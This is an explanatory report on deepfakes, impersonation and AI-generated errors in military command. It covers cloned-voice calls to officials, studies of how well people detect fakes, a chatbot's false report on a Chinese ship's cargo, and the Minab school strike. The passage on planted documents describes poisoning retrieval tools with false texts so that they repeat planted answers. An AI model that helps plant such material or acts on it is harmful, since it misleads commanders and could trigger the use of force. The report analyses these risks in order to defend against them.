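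In January 2024, three former members of Ukraine's International Legion, a unit of foreign volunteers, believed that former president Petro Poroshenko wanted to hire them. The Kyiv Independent's *Apparent Russian disinformation group posing as ex-president Poroshenko targets foreign fighters* found that the caller used doctored footage of Poroshenko and asked about weak points in the battle line, troop morale and recruitment. The lips in the video did not match the words, but the call lasted more than 24 minutes, and two of the three men agreed to join a fight against Zelensky's government.

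A forger can avoid having to fake lip movements by switching off the camera. Mint's *Russian pranksters trick 3 senior OpenAI officials in 17-minute call* (2026) reports that Vovan and Lexus, posing as the senior Ukrainian official Rustem Umerov, discussed military uses of AI with three of the company's national security staff. All three had held senior posts in governments or international bodies. Two said that they had met Umerov and were pleased to speak to him again, according to Infobae's *Bromistas rusos engañaron a directivos de OpenAI* (2026). Neither report says whether the pranksters used AI to alter the voice. The pranksters had first fooled a genuine Ukrainian official in San Francisco, who then arranged the meeting, so OpenAI's staff mistook the introduction for independent confirmation.

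### Recognising a voice and authenticating a message

People recognise a caller by comparing a voice, face or manner with memory, and a forger can copy anything that the public has seen or heard. Software can now clone a voice live, so an impostor can answer questions as they come, according to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do*. The article cites a finding by McAfee, which sells security software, that three seconds of speech are enough for an 85% voice match.

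Authentication is proof that a message comes from the person or office named as its sender. It usually depends on a secret that the real sender holds. Two officers with matching lists of codes can check each other if one reads out a challenge and the other gives the listed reply. They use each pair once, so an eavesdropper can't reuse a reply. Computers do something similar with a secret key, and they can also detect whether anyone has altered the message on the way. Because these checks don't depend on recognizing a voice, they work even when the sender is a stranger on a bad line, and a perfect imitation of the president fails without the secret.

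Bayes' rule can be used to compare a familiar voice with a correct code reply as evidence that a call is genuine. As an invented example, suppose a real minister sounds right to a listener 95% of the time and an impostor 1% of the time. A familiar voice then has a likelihood ratio of 95 in favour of a genuine call. If cloning lets impostors sound right 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the voice is almost worthless as evidence. An impostor guessing a four-digit code reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so a correct reply has a ratio of about 10,000. That ratio drops to about 900 if one impostor in 1,000 has stolen the list of codes.

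A second unauthenticated message is weaker confirmation than it seems. ITPro reports that the Italian private bank Fideuram lost $108 million after a WhatsApp message in the group chief executive's name and then a call in an AI imitation of a lawyer's voice. The message and call used different channels and appeared to come from different people, but the same forger was probably behind both.

### What a genuine nuclear order proves

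American nuclear orders are authenticated at every step. The president first proves his identity with the codes on his card, and launch crews then compare the codes in the order they receive with codes they already hold under seal. Cloning the president's voice would not give an impostor either set of codes.

The two-person rule guards against a different danger, that one person might misuse a weapon or make a mistake with it. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile control centre, two officers check the order and must turn their keys together, so a traitor or a gullible officer cannot launch alone. The rule covers the people who carry out an order but not the decision, which the president makes alone.

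These protections establish who gave an order, but not whether that person had been told the truth. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, separates "integrity of command", which ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, from "soundness of command", which is a check on the orders themselves. He writes about future autonomous forces but takes the distinction from nuclear command. Soundness can come from requiring more than one party to agree before the force is committed, or from letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality. Torges argues that commanders have good reason to build integrity because it protects their control, but often resist soundness because it limits them.

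Refusal on legal grounds would not help much against deception. An order to retaliate looks the same to a launch crew whether the attack is real or imaginary, and the crew has no satellite data to check. Suppose that a president would order a launch in half of the cases in which a warning convinced him, whether or not the warning was true. Once he is convinced, the order is equally probable either way, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. The crew learns that something convinced him, but the second officer's check of the codes gives no evidence of whether he was right.

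In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. The same question applies to a president who has been deceived. The argument for the Air Force's position is that crews who demanded evidence would be slow to launch, and an enemy could paralyse them by spreading doubt. That leaves the people around the president to check his judgement in the minutes before he gives the order.

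A smaller warning system has already failed in this way. On 13 January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency began a drill by telephoning the warning officers and posing as the US Pacific Command. The recording he played included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". One officer, who said he had believed it, sent a missile alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction by the same route. The supervisor had meant only to test his staff. The officer had the authority to send the alert and the system transmitted it correctly, so authenticating the alert would not have stopped it.

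### Phones and messaging apps

Codes protect the orders a president sends, but much of the information that reaches him and his ministers has no such protection. In mid-June 2025 an impostor posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal. According to a State Department cable described in *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025), the impostor left voicemails in an AI-generated voice for two of the five and probably wanted access to information or accounts. The department warned every American embassy and consulate (Fortune, 2025). One official called the attempt "not very sophisticated", and there is no public sign that any minister acted on the messages.

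A Signal message from Rubio would not have seemed strange to ministers, because American officials did use the app for military business. In March 2025 the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, set up a Signal group in which senior officials discussed air strikes on Yemen, and accidentally added a journalist. Signal's encryption stops outsiders from reading messages, but it does not prove that an account belongs to the person it names. Biometric Update's *AI voice deepfake of US Secretary of State triggers global security alert* reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was also in the group. That May an impostor who had obtained her phone contacts approached senators, governors and business leaders in her name.

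A forger who cannot fake a launch order could instead try to deceive the person authorized to give one. During a false alarm, a caller imitating a trusted general's voice might tell the president that radar had confirmed incoming missiles. If the president believed the caller and ordered a launch, the order would be genuine and every code would match. No such case is publicly known, and the formal warning conference would still give the president a chance to learn that the radars had detected nothing.

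Leaders have better reason to trust a call they place than one they receive, because an impostor would have to intercept an outgoing call to answer it. Trump, by his own account, telephoned a general in March 2026 to ask about the burning aircraft carrier. The same reassurance from an incoming call would have been much weaker evidence. Governments also keep hotlines for such questions. After the 2008 hoax, Pakistan added checks and filters for calls to its president. However, its staff had skipped the old checks because of a crisis, and messages to a leader's own phone do not pass through staff.

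## Whether trained officers can recognise fakes

Like Pakistan's officials in 2008, experienced military planners in a NATO experiment in late 2025 could have seen through a deception. They had accurate reports that contradicted a fabricated news video, but according to the only published account, they believed the video.

### The NATO planning experiment

That account comes from Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*. Rauschenbach runs the public-sector business of Reality Defender, which sells software that detects deepfakes and made the fakes for the experiment. The company worked with NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods of fighting, and the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA).

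The participants were "seasoned operational war planners", the staff officers who plan campaigns. They received what the organisers called "good AI" (trusted analytical tools and data streams) and "bad AI" (hostile analytical tools and deepfakes). Detailed, verified reports indicated no imminent threat, but a fabricated news video gave the planners a reason to act. Rauschenbach says they repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of this one video and ordered military action against a fictional region. The post attributes this to the combination of deepfakes and time pressure.

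NATO has published little to compare with this experiment, which was part of the Innovation Continuum, a yearly series of technology trials. The last event of 2025 took place in Istanbul from 13 to 17 October, but it isn't clear whether the planners' experiment ran there. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) describes secure communications, defences against drones and robotic mine clearance. NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) covers similar topics. Neither mentions deepfakes. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists cognitive warfare, its term for contests over how people perceive and decide, among the themes for 2026.

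Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* is based on Reality Defender's post, and GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* cites Biometric Update, so the post and the two articles count as one source.

Rauschenbach doesn't say how many planners took part, how many of them chose to attack, whether they decided alone or in teams, or how long they had. There is no public written analysis. Rauschenbach doesn't mention a control group in the post either, and this is the most serious gap, because players in a war game sometimes choose force without seeing a deepfake. If seven teams in ten would have attacked on the reports alone, eight in ten attacking after the video would be weak evidence that the video changed their decisions. The hostile analytical tools could also have affected the result,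 and time pressure can't be identified as a cause unless some planners worked without it.

The setting is another possible explanation, because organisers of military exercises routinely use mock news broadcasts to tell players what has happened in the scenario. A planner who has sat through many exercises could reasonably take a news video as part of the scenario, and would treat the same clip differently in a real headquarters. A better experiment would give some teams the reports alone, others the reports and the video, and others the reports and the same claim as text. It would also let everyone phone someone to check.

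The result is still plausible. Walker, a behavioural scientist at the NATO command, writes in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Applied Cognitive Effects Newsletter* (2026) that attention narrows under pressure and that whatever is easiest to see begins to feel most important. Walker offers this as an idea, without data, and doesn't discuss the experiment. A short video is easier to take in than a detailed report, so planners under pressure may give it more weight. The public evidence shows that some experienced planners acted on a fake while holding accurate reports, but not how often planners do this. The experiment doesn't support Biometric Update's conclusion that war planners are no better than anyone else at detecting deepfakes, because it tested only planners.

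### What people see in a single item

Controlled studies test the narrower skill of judging single items as real or fake. Usually half the items are fake, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found average accuracy of 55.5%. The confidence interval ran from 49% to 62%, so average accuracy was not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy was about 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio.

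Such averages combine results for fakes made with software of very different ages. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) describes an earlier study in which 304 people scored 66%. Fakes from that period were generally cruder, although age is only a rough guide to quality. In a 2020 experiment by Korshunov and Marcel, viewers accepted good-quality face swaps as real in 75.5% of cases. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake faces and finds that, in many of them, untrained people performed near chance on high-quality fakes.

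An overall score also does not show whether people accepted fakes or rejected genuine items, and these two mistakes have opposite consequences for a warning officer.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 adults, none of whom worked with AI or video, 18 real clips and 18 made with recent AI software, all silent. Viewers could replay each clip as often as they liked. They classified 60% of the clips correctly. They spotted 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They also judged 36% of the real clips to be fake.

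Viewers judged about 64% of genuine clips and 57% of Veo 3 clips to be real. If a clip must be one or the other, a viewer's opinion that it looks real is therefore almost no evidence that it is genuine, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If the alternative is an animated still, the ratio is about 3. These figures are rough because each technique had only six clips, so one unusually good fake could shift them.

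On average, viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called fewer than half of all clips AI-generated, which doesn't support the paper's claim that they tended to assume clips were synthetic. They did call real nature scenes AI-generated slightly more often than not.

Overhead images matter more to military analysts than video clips do. In a test reported in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), untrained evaluators judged 52 of 210 real images (25%) to be fake. They also mistook for real more than half of the fakes from the two most convincing methods. Professional interpreters might do better, especially if they had older images of the same site for comparison.

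People may have little unconscious ability to recognise fakes. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports on the eye movements of 40 people watching 80 real and AI-generated videos. Where people looked depended on whether they believed a video was real, not on whether it was. If they had been noticing flaws unconsciously, their eye movements would probably have differed between the real and fake videos.

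### Cloned voices

Much of the American warning procedure relies on speech, so the ability to recognise fake voices matters. In a 2023 study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 529 listeners identified synthetic speech correctly 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand raised their accuracy by only a few percentage points. Newer clones are harder to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in 2025 that listeners took a cloned voice for the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

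The 80% figure happens to match the one assumed in the invented example of the minister's telephone call, but the experiment doesn't measure that case exactly. Its listeners compared recordings of people they presumably didn't know, whereas a president has heard a trusted general for years and can ask questions. On the other hand, the listeners had clean recordings and weren't in an emergency.

### Intelligence analysts before and after training

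The best evidence about professionals comes from *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), in which Kamali, Gerstner (of the US National Security Agency) and colleagues tested 32 American intelligence analysts on photographs and on images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Each analyst judged 40 images, had 30 minutes of training and judged 40 more, with no time limit on the judgements. The images date from about 2024, so fakes made with today's software would probably be harder to spot.

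Before training, the analysts were about 70% accurate, while members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection from which the images came. The comparison is rough because the two groups saw somewhat different images, but it shows no advantage from working in intelligence. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics (examining files for signs of tampering) scored 63%, and those with some scored about 74%. Analysts with more than a year of this experience did no better than those with less than a year, though each group had only about ten people.

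The trainer taught analysts to look for implausible bodies, waxy textures, impossible objects, inconsistent light and details that didn't fit the place or period. The analysts then gave more specific written reasons, such as "chair seats don't levitate, usually".

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, and they attribute most of the gain to analysts rejecting fewer genuine images. Their published regression coefficients point to a smaller gain with a different cause. Half the analysts judged image set A before training and set B afterwards, and the other half did the reverse. On set A, untrained analysts scored 72% and trained analysts scored 78%. On set B, they scored 68% and 73%. The gain on the same images was therefore 5 or 6 points. The 9 points are the difference between one group's improvement (68% to 78%) and the other's (72% to 73%), and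 that difference arises mainly because set A was easier.

By the same arithmetic, the analysts improved by about 8 points at catching fakes and about 3 at accepting genuine photographs. Their ability to tell the two apart, which Kamali and colleagues measured separately, also rose, so the improvement is probably real. The table compares these recalculated error rates with the earlier results. Guessing would give 50% in either error column.

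| Who judged what | Fakes from | Fakes accepted | Genuine items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Veo 3 video (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 2025 | 57% | 36% |
| Public, animated stills (same study) | 2025 | 21% | 36% |
| Untrained evaluators, overhead images, two best methods | 2024 or earlier | 55–58% | 25% |
| Analysts before training (Kamali and colleagues) | About 2024 | About 23% | About 36% |
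| Analysts after training (same study) | About 2024 | About 15% | About 33% |

By these figures, an analyst's opinion that an image is genuine has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 before training and 4.6 after it. If the image had a 50% chance of being genuine, that opinion would raise the chance to about 74% before training and 82% after it. The opinion is useful evidence, especially after training, but it is far too weak to support a decision to use force.

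The high rate at which analysts reject genuine photographs is a more serious problem outside the laboratory, where fakes are rarer. If 20 of the 1,000 images reaching a watch centre were fake, trained analysts would catch 17 of them but wrongly reject about 320 genuine images. A centre that discarded every image its analysts doubted would lose about a third of its genuine images.

### Training, warnings and the clock

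Training can increase that loss. According to Kamali and colleagues, Chen and others trained people to spot fake faces in a 2025 study, which raised their success by nearly 20 points but lowered their accuracy on real faces by 5. Similar courses had the same side effect, even on "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. A written checklist without example pictures produced no significant improvement. The analysts avoided the side effect, perhaps because their trainer also showed them flaws in real photographs, such as those caused by compression, and warned them not to rely on any one clue.

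Nobody tested the analysts again weeks later. An online campaign by Facebook that taught people to spot false news made Americans 26.5% better at telling true headlines from false ones, but the effect didn't last. A warning crew might meet one important fake in a career, so how long the effect of training lasts matters as much as how well it works at first.

All these participants knew that they were looking for fakes, which is a stronger warning than most officers receive. Sarfraz and colleagues caution that detection studies may underestimate how easily deepfakes fool people, because they usually test people under ideal conditions. Ukrainian officials warned the public in advance about the fake surrender video of 2022, but the video was also poorly made and Zelensky quickly denied it, so it is impossible to tell how much the warning helped.

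There seems to be no published experiment comparing officers who judge fakes under time pressure with a group that has no time limit. Kamali's team found in an earlier online study that people did better when an image stayed on the screen longer. The analysts had no deadline, so their scores probably overstate how well a president with ten minutes or a ship captain with two would do.

### Why a staffed centre is a different case

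Asking more people to judge the same clip is a poor way to catch fakes. If each viewer independently accepts a fake 57% of the time, a majority vote of 11 viewers will accept it about 68% of the time. Voting amplifies the viewers' shared tendency, so it helps only when each viewer is right more often than wrong.

Unlike the participants in these studies, a centre can obtain evidence that didn't come from the image. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, somebody posted a picture, deliberately faked with AI, of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until staff had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. Nobody at Network Rail needed to be good at spotting fakes, because an inspector could go and look at the bridge. Stopping the trains was sensible even on weak evidence, since a collapse would have been far worse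 than a few late trains.

Having other evidence doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. NATO's planners reportedly had the equivalent of the inspector's report and ordered action anyway. Searching for more evidence can also mislead people. Research by Aslett and others (2024), cited by Kamali and colleagues, found that people who searched online to check false stories sometimes became more likely to believe them. A hurried officer who looks up a fake attack may find other accounts repeating it. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, recommend that military users combine forensic review and checks of provenance (the record of where an item came from) with verification procedures at command level. The command-level procedures matter most in a case like NATO's, where accurate reports had already arrived and the planners had to decide which source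 to believe.

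## False intelligence produced by a military's own AI tools

The NATO planners had accurate reports to check a fake video against. In spring 2026 American officers faced a harder case, in which the intelligence report itself was false. A colleague had produced it with a chatbot, and nothing suggests that an enemy was involved.

### The Chinese ship

The public account of the incident comes from one CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September 2026 and based on unnamed sources. Other outlets have retold the story but added almost no evidence, so all of this coverage counts as one source.

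During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command was examining the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst entered intelligence on the ship's manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

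Commanders treated the report like any other. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources described preparations to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were getting ready to board while military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it and found the mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that they stopped before anything happened on the water.

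| Part of the incident | What CNN's sources say | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | The chatbot misidentified it | What the ship was carrying |
| Software | It drew on public and classified material | Whether it was a commercial or a government chatbot |
| Analyst | Used AI for the finding and again for the format | Whether the analyst checked the answer or had doubts |
| Discovery | Officials took a closer look shortly before the boarding | Who asked for it, and whether any rule required it |
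| Danger | One source said it "almost started a war" | Whether commanders would have given the final order, and how China would have responded |

The most important question is who asked for the closer look. If a rule required someone to examine the underlying evidence before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though late, but if one officer happened to be curious, the next false report might get through. Nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*.

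Whether the chatbot was commercial may matter less. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

On this account, a person passed on a machine error without meaning to mislead anyone. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific replied to CNN's questions. Within two days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general (the departments' internal watchdogs) unrestricted access to investigate. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but the passages of the letter in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* don't confirm the incident. They cite only a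 "public report" and refer to a "potential" hallucination. The senators were reacting to CNN's article, and no inspector has published a finding.

CNN's evidence that American forces nearly boarded a ship is stronger than its evidence that they nearly started a war. American intelligence had been wrong about a Chinese ship before, without AI. In 1993 Washington accused the container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces shadowed it for weeks. Inspectors in the Saudi port of Dammam found none of the chemicals. China demanded an apology and the United States refused, but there was no fighting. However, both governments had time to arrange an inspection, which they would not have if commandos boarded a ship without warning in the middle of a war.

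### Why the report was believable

The report had the format that officers associate with finished intelligence. That format used to be some evidence of careful work, because a poorly checked report often looked thin. Software that makes careless reports look just as professional removes that evidence, much as voice cloning removes the evidence a familiar voice gives of who is speaking. Officers trained before chatbots may still trust the format as much as they used to.

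Uncertainty can also be lost when one document summarises another. Suppose a manifest describes some metal parts in a few vague words. An analyst is 70% sure what the parts are, thinks there is a 60% chance that such parts are meant for a nuclear programme rather than ordinary industry, and is 50% sure that they are on this ship. If each estimate assumes the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. Each step sounds reasonable with "probably" beside it, but a summary that drops the word all three times presents a roughly one-in-five possibility as fact.

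Analysts made this mistake long before chatbots. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on Iraq criticised "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the sources.

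Readers further along the chain were less able than the analyst to detect the false intelligence. Intelligence reports usually describe their sources in general terms to protect them, so a reader who cannot see the original material has no reason to be suspicious. The chatbot had also mixed public and secret information, so a commander reading a classified report might have assumed that the answer was based on intercepted communications even if it came mainly from a public web page.

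The claim was also plausible. The United States was at war with Iran partly over its nuclear programme, and the Wall Street Journal had reported in December 2025 that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military-related goods on their way from China to Iran. An officer who remembered that operation would have considered the claim more likely from the start than one who did not.

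Press coverage of the incident shows how quickly a claim changes as people repeat it. CNN's sources described components linked to a nuclear weapons programme. TechRadar's headline called these "nuclear arms on board", and the summary at the top of Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* described a planned boarding as an attack. Neither outlet had any reason to deceive, but a reader who saw only the headline or summary would misunderstand what the false report had claimed.

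### How a chatbot produces a false finding

A language model, the software behind a chatbot, writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on the words so far and on patterns in the text it learned from. Nothing in this process checks whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence can be as fluent and confident as a true one. Such false statements, called hallucinations, are hard to spot from the wording.

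Tools for analysts usually search a collection of documents for relevant passages and give them to the model along with the question. This makes the model less likely to invent facts, but errors can still occur. The search may return a document about another ship with a similar name, or miss the one document that explains an ambiguous entry. The model may misread a correct passage, or fill a gap between two passages with something plausible. CNN's article does not establish which of these happened.

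Part of the problem lies in how developers test models. Adam Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argued in 2025 that most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. The test could instead deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing would then earn

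*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* set at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the model gains by answering only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The same trade-off appeared earlier in the threshold for acting on a warning. An analyst asking whether a ship carries nuclear parts needs a high *t*, but the developers may have trained and tested the chatbot with *t* at zero.

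Asking AI for a summary creates a separate risk, because a summary has to leave things out and qualifications are easy to cut. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific texts. Compared with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of stating a result too broadly. The study didn't cover intelligence reports, but they also depend on phrases that limit a claim, so an analyst who asks AI to summarize a finding may get back a stronger version of it.

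### Planted documents

An adversary could produce the same kind of false report deliberately, by putting a false document where the software will find it. Anyone can publish on the web, and a tool that combines public pages with classified files may include material from a forged page in a secret report. A human reader might distrust the unfamiliar website, but the officer who receives the finished report never sees the site.

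In a 2024 experiment, Wei Zou and colleagues tested language models that search a collection of texts before answering. When the researchers added five false texts for each chosen question to a collection of millions, the models gave the planted answer about 90% of the time. The researchers wrote the false texts for those particular questions, so the result applies to attackers who can anticipate the questions.

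Evidence from the open web is more mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from a pro-Russian network called Pravda in 33% of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found that only about 5% of answers repeated such claims. They thought the false stories surfaced mainly on obscure subjects, which few reliable pages cover. Intelligence analysts can still be at risk, because they may need to ask about subjects as obscure as the cargo of one freighter.

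The Chinese ship report probably did not involve planted material, since no source has suggested it did. But a commander reading the finished report could not have told a hallucination from a forgery, just as the crews in June 1980 could not tell a broken circuit from an attack on their computers.

If officials leave a false report in a database after they discover the mistake, another analyst's chatbot may retrieve it and cite it in a new report. The two reports would then seem to confirm each other independently, although the second depends entirely on the first. Finding and withdrawing every copy is difficult once people have pasted the text into briefings.

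### How often the tools are wrong

There seems to be no published 2026 study of how often chatbots make mistakes in intelligence analysis. The closest comparisons come from law and news, and they tested older models. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools, which search a private collection before answering, much as an analyst's tool does. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists judged more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, poor or misleading sourcing in 31% and major errors of accuracy in 20%. Newer models are less prone to invention, as The Maritime Executive says, but nobody has published figures for the improvement on intelligence material.

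As with missile alarms, even a low error rate can produce mostly false reports when real cases are rare. If one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot reports them for 90% of those ships and 1% of the others, only about 8% of the ships it flags carry them. The chatbot would be right about 99% of all ships, but commanders would see mostly its mistakes because analysts write reports only about the flagged ones.

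The best-known American object-recognition system, Maven, began as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone footage and became a platform for planning strikes. It identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Bloomberg reported the same figure for recognising a tank in early 2024, compared with 84% when soldiers did the task, so the 60% figure is probably at least two years old. Israel's Lavender software, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, was wrong in as many as 10% of cases, according to a *+972 Magazine* investigation that Keating describes.

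### How widely the US military uses them

In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial language models. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people had used it within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. The department has roughly three million military and civilian personnel. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes the launch announcement, which promoted the site for deep research and for formatting documents. The analyst used AI for both, though CNN could not establish that GenAI.mil was the tool.

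In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that pushed the tools further into intelligence and planning. Engadget reports that the military then made a deal in February to use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, and reached agreements in May with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different tools under different instructions, and that no single rule defines how to verify AI-generated information before an operation.

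At this scale, rare mistakes become frequent. Twenty million prompts in five months is a low reading of "tens of millions". If one in 1,000 of those prompts contributed to an intelligence report, and 2% of those introduced a false statement that nobody noticed, there would be 400 false statements, or between two and three a day. Both fractions are guesses. One of CNN's sources said the ship report was not an isolated case, but gave no count.

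Most of these errors would be harmless, and the tools also have benefits. An analyst who can search thousands of intercepted messages in a minute may find a true warning that a person would have missed. There is no public record of how often this has happened, and because such successes usually stay secret, the public evidence is probably tilted towards failures. But veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has also increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and one source said that it "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

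### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, at least one American cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation, says that two missiles hit the building and that 123 of the dead were children.

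Public evidence shows some of what went wrong. The school once stood inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, but Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website and social media accounts. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified the missile fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

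The rest of the account comes from officials who spoke anonymously about the investigation, which the Pentagon has not released. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, so the military still listed a working school as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard.

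Accounts differ on whether anyone warned the commanders. The Los Angeles Times reported that the 2019 note never reached them. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, CNN had reported that the command ignored a warning that its intelligence was badly out of date. Both accounts could be true if there was more than one warning. A missing computer link explains the failure in the first, while the second would mean that somebody heard the warning and went ahead.

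Planners used Maven to prepare the strikes. The system, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract, combines satellite images, drone footage, radar data and intercepted signals in one display. It helps staff rank targets and choose weapons, and uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, for some of this work. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut much of the staff's work on target lists from hours to minutes.

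### Whether AI was to blame

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said that people caused the error. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that any AI system chose the school independently. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that people kept the final decision on what to strike.

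Bloomberg's sources do not contradict this, but they said that some of Central Command's staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, Maven contributed without producing any false statement, because people skipped a check that they thought it had done. The officials also blamed the rush to finish the target list and cuts to the teams that assess risks to civilians. No one from those teams reviewed the site. It is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional military procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target.

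An outdated database can cause such a strike without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the error did not contain the embassy's correct address, and an intelligence officer's doubts never reached the people who could have stopped the attack. The bombing resembles the Minab strike closely enough to support the view that bad records and unheard doubts are an older problem than AI.

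Speed is the stronger argument for giving AI part of the blame. If a careful review takes two staff hours, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. When planners built target lists by hand, the slow work limited the number of targets but also gave them a chance to notice mistakes. Software removed that limit, while the number of people available to check targets fell. If 1% of the entries were out of date, an invented but plausible figure, a list of 1,000 would contain ten wrong targets.

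The Minab strike was an accident caused by a false record that people left in place, whereas the ship report began with a machine error. Better image recognition would have done little to protect the school, because it was exactly where the database placed it. The boarding also received more attention than the strike. It was a single, unusual operation against a ship belonging to a nuclear power, and officials re-examined the evidence, while the school was one entry in a list of more than 1,000.

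### What changed after the strike

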